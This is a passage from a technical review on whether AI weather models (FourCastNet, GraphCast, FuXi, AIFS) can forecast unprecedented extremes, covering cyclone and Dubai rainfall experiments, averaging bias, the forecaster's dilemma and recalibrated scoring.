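The scale $s$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and the shape $\gamma$ sets how heavy the tail is. When $\gamma = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-z/s}$. If the threshold is 38 °C, exceeded on 1% of afternoons, and $s$ = 1 °C, an afternoon above 43 °C has a chance of about 1 in 15,000 with $\gamma = 0$ but is impossible with $\gamma = -0.2$. Yet among 50 past afternoons above 38 °C, the expected number above 40 °C would be about seven with $\gamma = 0$ and about four with $\gamma = -0.2$, a difference that could easily be chance.

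Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of their method tends to zero as the data grow and the threshold moves outwards with them, up to a boundary that depends on the tails. Their theory covers only distributions without an upper limit, but climate scientists usually estimate a negative $\gamma$ for hot extremes, which implies a limit. The method also adds up the separate effects of its inputs, whereas heat, moisture and wind interact in the atmosphere. The theory therefore shows that extrapolation from data is possible, but forecasting a heatwave would require much more.

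### Where physical equations extrapolate, and where they don't

Physical equations are also assumptions about how relations continue beyond past data, but they are far better tested than any of those above. Energy is conserved at 50 °C just as it is at 20 °C, but a weather model needs more than conservation laws to forecast a temperature.

On a summer afternoon, the energy that the ground takes in from the sun and sky, minus what it radiates away, has three main uses:

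$$R = H + E + G$$

$H$ heats the air, $E$ evaporates water and $G$ warms the soil below. Suppose $R$ is 500 watts per square metre and $G$ is 50. If evaporation uses 300, 150 is left to heat the air. If the soil dries out and evaporation falls to 100, the air receives 350, which is one reason droughts make heatwaves worse. The parts must add up to 500, but the equation doesn't fix how much goes to evaporation. The model estimates that amount with an approximate formula based on soil moisture, vegetation and wind. If the formula puts evaporation at 150 instead of 100 in an extreme drought, the budget still balances, but the air receives too little heat.

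Modellers choose and adjust such formulas, for turbulence and clouds as well as soil, using measurements of past conditions. Messori and colleagues warn in their review that formulas that work well in most weather may do worse in extremes. In this respect a physics-based model also extrapolates from past data, but its formulas have few adjustable numbers and operate inside equations that limit the effect of their errors. In the example, an error of 50 in evaporation can't become an error of 500 in heating. The AI models in the April study have no energy budget to impose such a limit.

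The approximations also affect the AI models indirectly. Where observations are sparse, a network trained on ERA5 partly learns the formulas of the physics-based model used to produce that dataset, along with their errors.

Physics-based models have also done worse than AI models on some records, at least in some respects. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and brought record drops in temperature, including one of more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that three to four days ahead, AI models forecast the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models missed the extreme temperature contrast across the front. High-resolution physics-based forecasts had sharper contrasts, though still weaker than observed, and a simulation on a 600-metre grid still moved the front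 too slowly. The researchers who studied the front suspected that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts usually move.

Forecasts of the July 2021 rainfall in Henan, China, which broke the national record for rain in one hour, were similarly mixed. GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more.

A physics-based model can also overestimate extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that in 2022 the IFS ensemble too often predicted heat far beyond the old records. A formula that dries the soil too quickly or a starting state that is slightly too warm could cause such an error.

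## Tests with storms missing from the training data or from the region

Researchers have to train the same network with and without examples of one kind of weather to separate errors caused by the missing examples from errors the model would have made anyway. A group at the University of Chicago did this for tropical cyclones. The group also studied a rainstorm in Dubai that was unprecedented for the region but not for the world.

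### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Sun and colleagues instead used the pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least 12 hours. For comparison, a typical Category 3 storm in ERA5 has a central pressure of about 987 hPa, and normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.

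They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, about 54,000 global states, in five versions:

| Version | States removed | Strong cyclones left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | All |
| Rand | A random 25%, none of them with a strong cyclone | All |
| noTC | Every state with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics (25%) | None |
| noWP | As noTC, but only for the western Pacific | Those in other oceans |
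| noNA | As noTC, but only for the North Atlantic | Those in other oceans |

Removing the strong cyclones took away a quarter of noTC's training data. Rand, the control, lost just as much data but did about as well as Full, which suggests that having less data doesn't explain noTC's worse forecasts.

The group trained each version five times from different random parameters, making 25 networks, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each version produced 255 forecasts per storm.

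One test storm was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. In ERA5, its pressure fell to 960 hPa, according to a later article about the experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. In almost all the Full and Rand forecasts, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every noTC forecast, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days.

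Almost all the Rand forecasts put Lee's lowest pressure at most 10 hPa too high, while the noTC forecasts put it at least 20 hPa too high. So at least half of noTC's error came from the missing storms. This is the best evidence so far that a weather network doesn't reliably predict beyond the range of its training data. The rest of the error has another cause, because Full and Rand also tended to underestimate the 20 storms, despite training on storms of that strength.

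The noTC networks had no hard ceiling on storm strength. Their training data contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa, but their forecasts for the 20 storms typically reached about 980 hPa. For Lee, the forecasts went at most 8 hPa below the training limit, while the observed pressure was 28 hPa below it. This resembles the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues described. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

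Sun and colleagues are most concerned about false negatives, where a model forecasts a moderate storm and a devastating one arrives. Forecasters could not have spotted the error from the noTC forecasts, because all 255 put Lee well short of Category 5 and forecasters normally treat such agreement as a reason for confidence. Routine testing would have missed the problem too, because noTC did about as well as Full on global weather, on Category 1–2 storms and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

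The test was harsh, though, because the noTC version had to get from Category 2 to Category 5 with no examples in between, whereas many weather records beat the old one by only a small margin. The group also added random noise to the inputs during training, which they found essential for stable ensemble forecasts. A network trained this way may learn to treat part of any unusual input as noise and pull it back towards familiar values. All five versions had the same noise, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own, but it could have made that difference larger. The experiment didn't include a physics-based model, so it measures the effect of missing examples but doesn't show whether AI or physics-based models forecast such storms better.

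### Strong cyclones in another ocean

The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better there than noTC. They forecast that every Category 5 storm tested in that ocean would strengthen, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. The researchers found this surprising, because a network could have learned that the western Pacific has no strong cyclones.

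Neither version matched Full overall. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because fewer strong storms remained in the training data. That is plausible for noWP, since the western Pacific accounted for about half of the cyclones removed from noTC's training data. It is less convincing for noNA, because the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the states removed. The network may have learned rules about strong cyclones that were partly specific to each ocean, so they only partly applied in another.

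This result weakens the case for treating every local record as outside the training data. If strong cyclones in the Atlantic help a network forecast one in the Pacific, heat in other regions may help it forecast a record in California. But if examples from elsewhere help only partly, some of the bias that Zhang and colleagues found could remain. The events also have to involve similar physics, which is why mid-latitude storms with equally low pressures didn't help noTC.

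What carried over between oceans doesn't seem to have been a law of physics. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the speed of the circling wind, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a number that represents the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre, with $f = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ per second, the pressure surface must rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre from the centre.

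The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Forecasts from both Full and noTC violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the difference between the two versions was within the uncertainty. Despite this, Full predicted strong cyclones fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that noTC failed mainly because it lacked examples of such storms, and that forcing a network to satisfy the balance might not help it forecast unprecedented ones.

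### The Dubai storm of April 2024

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In their Dubai paper, Sun and colleagues compared forecasts of this storm from GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, using rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city:

| | Peak rain in 12 hours |
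|---|---|
| Highest value in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| The 2024 storm in ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast and AIFS, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm each |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

AIFS was also about as good as GraphCast seven to eight days ahead. Five days ahead, all three models predicted the timing to within 12 hours. Over the whole event, GraphCast's total was about 10% too low and AIFS's about 15% too low. Neither model can have had a cap near the highest local value, at least for rain.

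Sun and colleagues consider two ways a network could have managed this. One is extrapolation, which they define as learning from weaker storms near Dubai. The other is translocation, which means learning from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind in other regions. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, a low-pressure system with warm and cold fronts. The group searched ERA5 for similar winter storms between 20° and 50° N, excluding tropical cyclones, and found many that brought more than 60 mm in 12 hours, with a maximum of 126 mm. GraphCast and AIFS therefore had plenty of relevant examples.

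To see whether the models could draw on distant regions, the researchers calculated their effective receptive fields. This is the part of the input that affects a given output. They took the rain forecast for the wettest grid cell near Dubai, $P_{\text{Dubai}}$, six hours ahead, and calculated how much it would change if each input value $X$ changed slightly:

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{Dubai}}}{\partial X}$$

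Where this derivative is zero, the weather has no effect on the forecast. GraphCast's forecast depended mainly on nearby weather, but the model's receptive field covered the whole globe. AIFS's receptive field was a wide band of latitudes. Both fields included much of the area from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, which is too far for any physical influence to travel in six hours, because sound covers only about 6,500 km in that time.

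This is fairly weak evidence for translocation, and Sun and colleagues accept that a wide receptive field doesn't guarantee it. The receptive field describes which places affect one forecast, while translocation depends on which past storms shaped the network's parameters. A network that used only nearby weather could still translocate if it applied the same parameters everywhere, because heavy rain in Florida would change the parameters it uses for Dubai.

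The group's fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. In data for 2008–2017, they found storms similar to Dubai's outside a 5° × 5° box around the city and capped their rain at 15 mm in six hours, equivalent to 30 mm in 12 hours and close to Dubai's old maximum. They then trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast peak for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, even though Dubai's own data stayed the same. If GraphCast had learned about heavy rain there only from local storms, the forecast should hardly have changed. The fine-tuned model still forecast the large-scale winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy on 72 dates in 2024 was almost the same as before.

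So what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai, which is good evidence for translocation. But the experiment doesn't establish that GraphCast would have failed without strong storms to learn from, because it capped the rain instead of removing the storms. The noTC version of FourCastNet had no examples of strong cyclones, whereas the fine-tuned GraphCast had many examples of strong storms with the wrong amount of rain. Even a network that could extrapolate would have learned from these examples the false limit of 30 mm in 12 hours. A better test might leave the heaviest rain out of the error calculation during training, so that the network isn't trained to match false amounts.

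Sun and colleagues also checked the five heaviest rainfalls that similar storms produced in the northern mid-latitudes in 2020–2023. Each brought about 90–100 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. The training data included 126 mm, so none of these amounts was unprecedented. The group takes this shortfall within the training range as a sign that GraphCast can't extrapolate, but acknowledges that smoothing could have hidden some ability to do so. For the wider dispute, it matters more that GraphCast can greatly underestimate extremes that aren't new.

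FuXi's forecasts for Dubai also point to smoothing. Its peak was a third higher than the old local maximum one day ahead, but below that maximum five days ahead. FuXi uses a single network for the first five days, so the network that made the weaker forecast was able to produce the higher amount. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak five-day forecast largely to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Training on long forecasts can make this worse, because small features are unpredictable at long lead times and smoothing them out reduces the network's error. FuXi's developers put particular effort into reducing errors at long lead times.

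The Dubai paper doesn't analyse physics-based forecasts, but Magnusson and colleagues' ECMWF analysis does. Ten days before the storm, the average of the IFS ensemble was already at or above the highest value in 1,800 past forecasts for that time of year. From about a week ahead, the average stayed around 70–80 mm in 24 hours. The signal appeared in AIFS forecasts one to two days later than in the IFS ensemble, and the AIFS rainfall map was much smoother, though with more than 100 mm at the wettest point. The physics-based ensemble therefore gave the better early warning in this case.

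Magnusson and colleagues also found the large-scale weather extraordinarily predictable. This makes the success of GraphCast and AIFS less surprising, since smoothing does less harm to a forecast when the possible outcomes are similar. Rainfall at any one location was much harder to predict. Even on the last day, IFS ensemble members for Dubai ranged from 20 mm to almost 200 mm. ECMWF's best estimate for the city's grid cell was 48 mm, a third of what the airport measured. A forecast can therefore match a gridded dataset and still be far too low for a particular location.

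In October 2026 the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth presented the research in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. A longer version of the headline adds an essential condition, "by Learning from Other Regions". Two months earlier, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, from the same group, had listed the inability to forecast unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. Both statements can be true if the headline refers to events new to a region and the list refers to events new to the world.

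### StormGen and Hurricane Harvey

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, generates possible storms for flood planners in southeast Texas, where ten years of detailed rainfall maps contain very few severe storms. It normally receives the first six hours of rain from a real storm and a description of the storm to generate, such as its duration and peak rainfall. It then maps all the later hours at once. Because it starts from random noise, it can generate many different storms from the same first six hours.

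To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 storms from the start of each removed storm. For a typical removed storm, about 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. If the real storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 100 mm per hour, a match had to last 32–50 hours and peak at 80–125 mm per hour. The share of matches didn't systematically decline for more severe storms.

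StormGen can therefore generate storms beyond a boundary in its training data, which is evidence against a general ceiling on what neural networks produce. But the boundary was based on combinations of length and intensity. Some of the missing storms may have been new only in being both long and intense, without exceeding the length of the longest storm left in training or the intensity of the most intense one.

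The task is also much easier than forecasting, because Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm. They specified an extreme category based on the training data, though not the missing storm's own duration or peak. A forecasting model has to predict from the current weather whether a storm will become extreme, and the noTC version of FourCastNet failed to do this. Since every storm in this test became extreme, the test can't show how often StormGen would generate an extreme storm from the start of an ordinary one.

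From one hour of rain near the time of Harvey's landfall, StormGen generated 64 possible storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, a range that includes the 71 hours of available data. Over the next 24 hours, their median rainfall across two river catchments in Houston was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen's median was 60% too high, whereas AI weather models usually underestimate extremes. The researchers acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and say that its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

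Some of the paper's other comparisons provide little evidence of extrapolation. StormGen appears to keep storms realistic for longer than NowcastNet, an AI model for short-range rain forecasts, but the supplement describes the fields and forecasts in this comparison as constructed examples. The estimate of how well extra storms fill gaps in a flood record uses altered versions of past rainfall instead of StormGen's output.

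### Would other architectures fail in the same way?

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet for the cyclone experiment because its code was public and it took much less computing power to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast. Training each of the 25 networks still took about a week on four graphics processors. The team expects other AI models to fail in the same way, because these also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one without built-in physics. They also cite a study in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models.

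Some weaknesses appear across very different architectures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that both deterministic and generative AI models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny differences in the starting state, and they trace this to gaps in the training data. Missing cyclones are also a gap in the data, so it's reasonable to expect other networks to have trouble with them. The November review by Messori and colleagues gives an example involving cold spells in Eurasia. A version of FuXi for longer-range forecasts predicted them three to four weeks ahead, but did less well when the atmospheric circulation was unusual and the training data contained few similar cases.

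However, the size of the failure may differ in other AI models. FourCastNet uses AFNO, the architecture that did much worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in the Oroville Dam experiment of *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, so it may be worse than most AI models at handling unfamiliar states. GraphCast's and FuXi's Dubai forecasts also differed a lot, although both models had trained on ERA5.

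It is also unclear whether a result for cyclones applies to heat. Sun and colleagues think networks might be able to learn some kinds of extremes from weaker examples, and they call for similar experiments on other types of weather. The obvious experiment for the April dispute would be to remove the hottest afternoons from the training data, first everywhere and then in one region only.

All 25 networks were also deterministic. Their 255 forecasts per storm differed only because of the starting states and the networks' random initial parameters, and the group didn't train any network to represent a range of possible outcomes. The theory behind engression suggests that a network trained to do so could extrapolate further from the same data. Repeating the noTC experiment with one of the newer AI ensembles would test this directly, but it would mean training a model from scratch, probably several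 times, and each run would take more compute.

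## Why a forecast of the average understates extremes

A deterministic AI model has to give one number for an outcome that nobody can know exactly. The October critics argue that this explains much of what the April study found, even if the models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues, who make the case most directly, say that the AI models' forecasts are statistical averages, while HRES is a single run that follows one possible course of the weather, so comparing them on extremes confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

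The Geneva–KIT explanation is right that a forecast of the average understates extremes. This explains the AI models' growing bias and their failure to predict records fairly well, but it explains much less well why HRES did better.

### The forecast with the smallest squared error

Suppose that, three days before an August afternoon, the weather could still turn out in three ways: 34 °C with a probability of 40%, 38 °C with 40%, and 42 °C with 20%. The old record is 40 °C (all invented numbers). If $Y$ is the temperature and $f$ the forecast, the expected squared error is

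$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big] = \text{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-f\big)^2$$

The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when $f$ equals the conditional mean, here 37.2 °C. Even a network that had learned everything knowable about this situation would forecast 37.2 °C. If the temperature then reached 42 °C, the forecast would be 4.8 °C too low and would miss the record. Forecasting 42 °C would raise the expected squared error from 9 to 32.

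The forecast would be the same if the town had already reached 45 °C many times, so the error does not come from extrapolating beyond the old record.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error. The forecast that minimizes the expected absolute error is the median, which is 38 °C in this example and also misses the record.

Squared error also discourages forecasts of sharp features whose position is uncertain. Suppose a front will bring a wind of 20 m/s to one of two neighbouring cells, with even odds, while the other stays at 10 m/s. A forecast that puts the front in one cell is perfect half the time. The other half, it is 10 m/s too high in one cell and 10 m/s too low in the other, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its squared errors then add up to 200, so its expected total is 100. A forecast of 15 m/s in both cells always has a lower total,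 50, but it never contains a wind of 20 m/s. A physics-based run puts the front in one cell and so risks the double penalty every time.

Averaging should hide more extremes at longer lead times, because the possible outcomes are further apart. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how many records each model forecast over land in 2020, on a coarser grid than the April study's:

| Records forecast | 2 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead | Records in ERA5 |
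|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi, cold | 694 | 705 | 19 | 1,084 |
| FuXi, wind | 1,096 | 795 | 38 | 2,676 |
| GraphCast, heat | 3,888 | 2,604 | 1,966 | 7,754 |
| GraphCast, cold | 562 | 625 | 1,159 | 1,084 |
| HRES, wind | 4,438 | 4,533 | 4,681 | 2,676 |

The number of cold and wind records that FuXi forecasts falls almost to zero by day ten. This is good evidence for averaging, because a cap set by the training data should be about the same at every lead time. Averaging can't explain why the number of cold records in GraphCast's forecasts doubled, but a gradual cooling of its forecasts over land might.

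Running a deterministic network many times from slightly altered starting states doesn't fully restore the missing extremes. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50 such forecasts each with GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO. These ensembles came closer to the IFS ensemble and to AIFS's ensemble version, but didn't match them. The choice of network mattered more than the method of altering the starting state.

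Averaging doesn't explain every error in AI weather models, though. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same squared-error loss on an artificial chaotic system. The networks with nearly complete data reproduced something much like the butterfly effect, so the loss can't be the main reason AI weather models lack it.

### The bias of a perfect forecast

The size of the effect on a record benchmark is easy to calculate in a simple model. Write the temperature at one place, measured from its average for the time of year, as a predictable part plus a surprise:

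$$Y = M + e$$

$M$ is the conditional mean, and $e$ averages zero and is independent of $M$. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance of $Y$ that comes from $M$. If both parts have normal distributions, $M$ averages $R^2y$ over all the days when $Y = y$. The mean error of a perfect forecast $M$ on those days is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M - Y \mid Y = y] = -(1-R^2)\,y$$

On an extremely hot day, the predictable part was usually high and the surprise was usually positive too. $M$ can't include the surprise.

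If temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and the forecast has $R^2 = 0.9$, the forecast has no bias over all days and a typical error of 1.6 °C. But it is on average 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above average, and 2 °C too low on days 20 °C above average. Even a perfect forecast of the average has a bias that grows linearly in this way, though Zhang and colleagues took the nearly linear growth of the AI models' bias as a sign of an implicit cap.

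It also forecasts too few records. If the old record is 15 °C (three standard deviations) above average, $M$ exceeds it about 58% as often as $Y$ does.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions. For any fixed state of knowledge, a perfect forecast of the average is too low on the outcomes that pass a threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces this bias. They note that a real bias curve combines many places and weather situations, so it need not grow steadily, and that their proof assumes the same dataset is used to select the records and measure the errors.

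### The forecaster's dilemma

The bias appears because the evaluator picks the cases by their outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecasts only for days when this happens, the forecasts will seem too low even if they were perfectly calibrated.

The name comes from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), which points out that if forecasts are evaluated only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Milder exaggeration also improves scores on extremes. In the simple model, adding 1.5 °C to every forecast cuts the RMSE on days at +15 °C from 2.1 °C to 1.5 °C. It raises the RMSE over all days from 1.6 °C to 2.2 °C, but a benchmark of records doesn't measure that increase.

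Zhang and colleagues accept that the error on observed records shouldn't be the only criterion. They reply that the models have errors of similar size over all cases, so none of them seems to exaggerate extremes. That is a fair defence of HRES, but selecting cases by outcome also penalises an accurate forecast of the average, whether or not the competing forecast exaggerates.

Their precision–recall curves are a better answer because they count false alarms as well as missed records. Their check on cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record is also better, because those cases are selected without using the outcome.

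### A single simulation with the same information

If averaging explained the whole result, a single simulation with no better information than the AI model should also beat it on records. Such a simulation can be written as $M + e'$. The surprise $e'$ has the same distribution as $e$ but is independent of it, because the simulation and the real weather take different courses. With the same numbers as before and a record at +15 °C, the two forecasts compare as follows:

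| | Average, $M$ | Single simulation, $M + e'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all days | 1.58 °C | 2.24 °C |
| Mean bias on days at +15 °C | −1.5 °C | −1.5 °C |
| RMSE on days at +15 °C | 2.12 °C | 2.65 °C |
| Records forecast per 100 that occur | 58 | 100 |
| Precision | 74% | 45% |
| Recall | 43% | 45% |
| Precision and recall if each forecasts 100 | 59% | 45% |

The last row uses a lower threshold for $M$, chosen so that $M$ forecasts the right number of records. The April study made a similar adjustment when it shifted the forecasts.

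On record days, the simulation has the same bias as the average, because it can't predict the real surprise either. The simulated surprise averages zero on those days, so it adds scatter without reducing the bias. The simulation still forecasts the right number of records, but often on the wrong days.

This matches what Zhang and colleagues found for the AI models, but not what they found for HRES. HRES had a smaller bias, a smaller error on records and better precision–recall curves than the AI models, and an equally informed simulation would have none of these advantages. HRES also had smaller errors than GraphCast on the records that both forecast, where averaging should have helped GraphCast. When cases are selected only by their forecasts, $M$ has no bias, while the simulation tends to be too high because its own surprise helped it pass the threshold.

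On observed heat records in 2022, HRES was above the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80% of the time, and so had a much smaller error. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to HRES being a single physical run, which doesn't shrink towards the average. But in the simple model, $e'$ is independent of the real surprise, so a single run should be above the average on only about half of the records. The other 30 percentage points need a different explanation. One possibility is that the ensemble ran on a coarser grid than HRES in 2022. Wessel and colleagues also found that observed temperatures were above every ensemble member much more often than below every one, so the ensemble was probably too cool on many of these days, and HRES may have had a smaller cool bias.

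### What could have given HRES its advantage

With only slightly better information, a physics-based model such as HRES can beat a forecast of the average on records and still be worse on ordinary days. In the simple model, a single simulation has the same error as the average at +15 °C if it can predict 93% of the variance instead of 90%. At +20 °C its RMSE is lower than the average's (2.3 °C against 2.5 °C), but over all days it is higher (1.9 °C against 1.6 °C). This advantage wouldn't make HRES's bias as small as the one in the study, though.

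Some of that information could come from the starting state. HRES starts with an estimate of soil moisture, which isn't among the four surface variables that Pangu-Weather receives. This should matter most at short lead times, before errors in the starting state have grown, which is when HRES's advantage was largest. But the AI models' starting states included some later observations that HRES didn't have.

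HRES's finer grid could also help, especially with wind near coasts and mountains. This would be an advantage for users, but it has little to do with physical equations, because developers can train an AI model on a finer grid.

Part of HRES's advantage may come from the scoring. The study scored HRES against HRES-fc0, which comes from the same physics-based model, so the two probably share some errors that don't show up in the score. The selection of cases also affected the models unequally. The main comparison picked the records from ERA5, even for HRES. Some ERA5 values are records partly because ERA5 is too high there, which counts against the AI models but not against HRES, because HRES-fc0 doesn't have the same error. In the 2020 reanalysis by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES's typical error two days ahead, scored against HRES-fc0, was 0.96 °C over all cases, 1.16 °C on heat records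 picked from HRES-fc0, and only 0.87 °C on heat records picked from ERA5. So HRES seemed to do better on records than on ordinary days when the records were picked from ERA5. The April study's operational check avoided this problem by using HRES-fc0 for both selection and scoring, and HRES still performed better than the AI models.

The remaining possibility is a real extrapolation failure. Everything above assumes that the AI model forecasts the true conditional mean, but a network could estimate that mean well in familiar weather and pull its estimate towards familiar values in unfamiliar weather. Its forecasts would then contain less information about records than about ordinary days, and HRES could beat it on records without being better in general.

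### The slope of the bias

When the bias is plotted against the record exceedance, a hard cap at the old record gives a slope of −1, while averaging in the simple model gives a slope of $-(1-R^2)$, or −0.1 in the example. With averaging, an exceedance of 6 °C would change the bias by only −0.6 °C.

The April study's heat results rule out a hard cap at the old local record, but its plots for cold and wind could fit a slope close to −1. Even for heat, the slope is probably much steeper than −0.1, because the steady growth is easy to see on plots spanning several degrees.

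But a steep slope doesn't prove that extrapolation failed. The figure of −0.1 depends on surprises having a normal distribution and being equally large in all weather. More generally, the bias of a perfect average is minus the average surprise on the selected days. Suppose $M$ never goes beyond 10 °C above normal at some place, and anything hotter requires a rare, unpredictable event. A day at +15 °C then requires a surprise of at least 5 °C, and a day at +20 °C at least 10 °C. For the most extreme days the slope is close to −1, although the forecast is still perfect.

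The size of the errors provides another check. In the data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast's typical error two days ahead was 0.98 °C over all land cases, scored against ERA5. If that uncertainty is the same every day, then for days three standard deviations above normal, the simple model predicts an RMSE of about 1.1 °C where the standard deviation is 5 °C and 1.3 °C where it is 3 °C. GraphCast's RMSE was 1.42 °C on heat records and 2.00 °C on cold records. Averaging could explain most of the extra error on heat records, but much less of it on cold records. Either cold records are unusually hard to predict, or GraphCast forecasts them poorly for another reason. This estimate is rough because records aren't all three standard deviations from normal and cold extremes often have a longer tail.

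If large, unpredictable surprises caused the steep slope, HRES forecasts based on equally good information should have had the same bias. Their bias was much smaller in the study, so surprises alone can't explain the gap, though the mismatch in reference data could account for part of it.

### Recalibrating both kinds of forecast

Another approach is to remove the difference between averages and single simulations before comparing them. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, first show why this matters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes of an artificial weather variable and made four forecasts that all contain the same information:

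| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Loss for the 90th percentile | Potential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each ordinary measure favours the forecast designed for it. The potential score treats all four forecasts alike because it first converts each one into a probability distribution in the same way.

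The conversion takes a year of forecasts for one grid cell and lead time and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then assigns each forecast a distribution made up of temperatures observed in that year. A higher forecast can't receive a lower distribution. Within this rule, the method chooses the distributions with the best continuous ranked probability score, which measures, in degrees, how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so a model that forecast 37 °C before every 40 °C afternoon and 38 °C before every 42 °C afternoon would not be penalized for being too cool.

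Gneiting and colleagues calculated potential scores for all weather in 2020, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the same IFS analyses as HRES. GraphCast had the best potential score for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than HRES for pressure and wind but worse for temperature. However, the training data for this version of GraphCast included 2020.

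Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extended the method to extremes. They kept only the part of the score above a threshold $t$:

$$\int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below $z$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed value $y$ is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. If the old record is 40.0 °C, the score penalizes a forecast that gives a 30% chance of beating it when the day reaches only 35 °C. The average covers every day, so the score counts false alarms as well as misses and avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

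They scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES against ERA5 on a global 1.5° grid that included the oceans. With monthly records from 1979–2019 as thresholds, 2020 had 28,490 heat records, 3,500 cold records and 7,320 wind records. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, including rain, and for every type of record and lead time. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28.2% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. Biegert and colleagues report broadly consistent results when they use IFS analyses as the reference.

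The AI models' forecasts were too mild, but they tended to be high on the days when records were set. A forecaster who knew how a model usually errs could have used that pattern. These results contradict the idea that the AI forecasts contained less information about records than HRES forecasts did.

The method has two weaknesses, though. First, it fits the distributions to the same year that it scores. Only about a third of the grid points had any heat record in 2020. At a place with a single record, the method can give a model a perfect score for that day if its forecast was higher, relative to the old record, than on any other day of the year, even if it was many degrees too low. The conversion was fitted to data that include the new record, so it can add the missing degrees.

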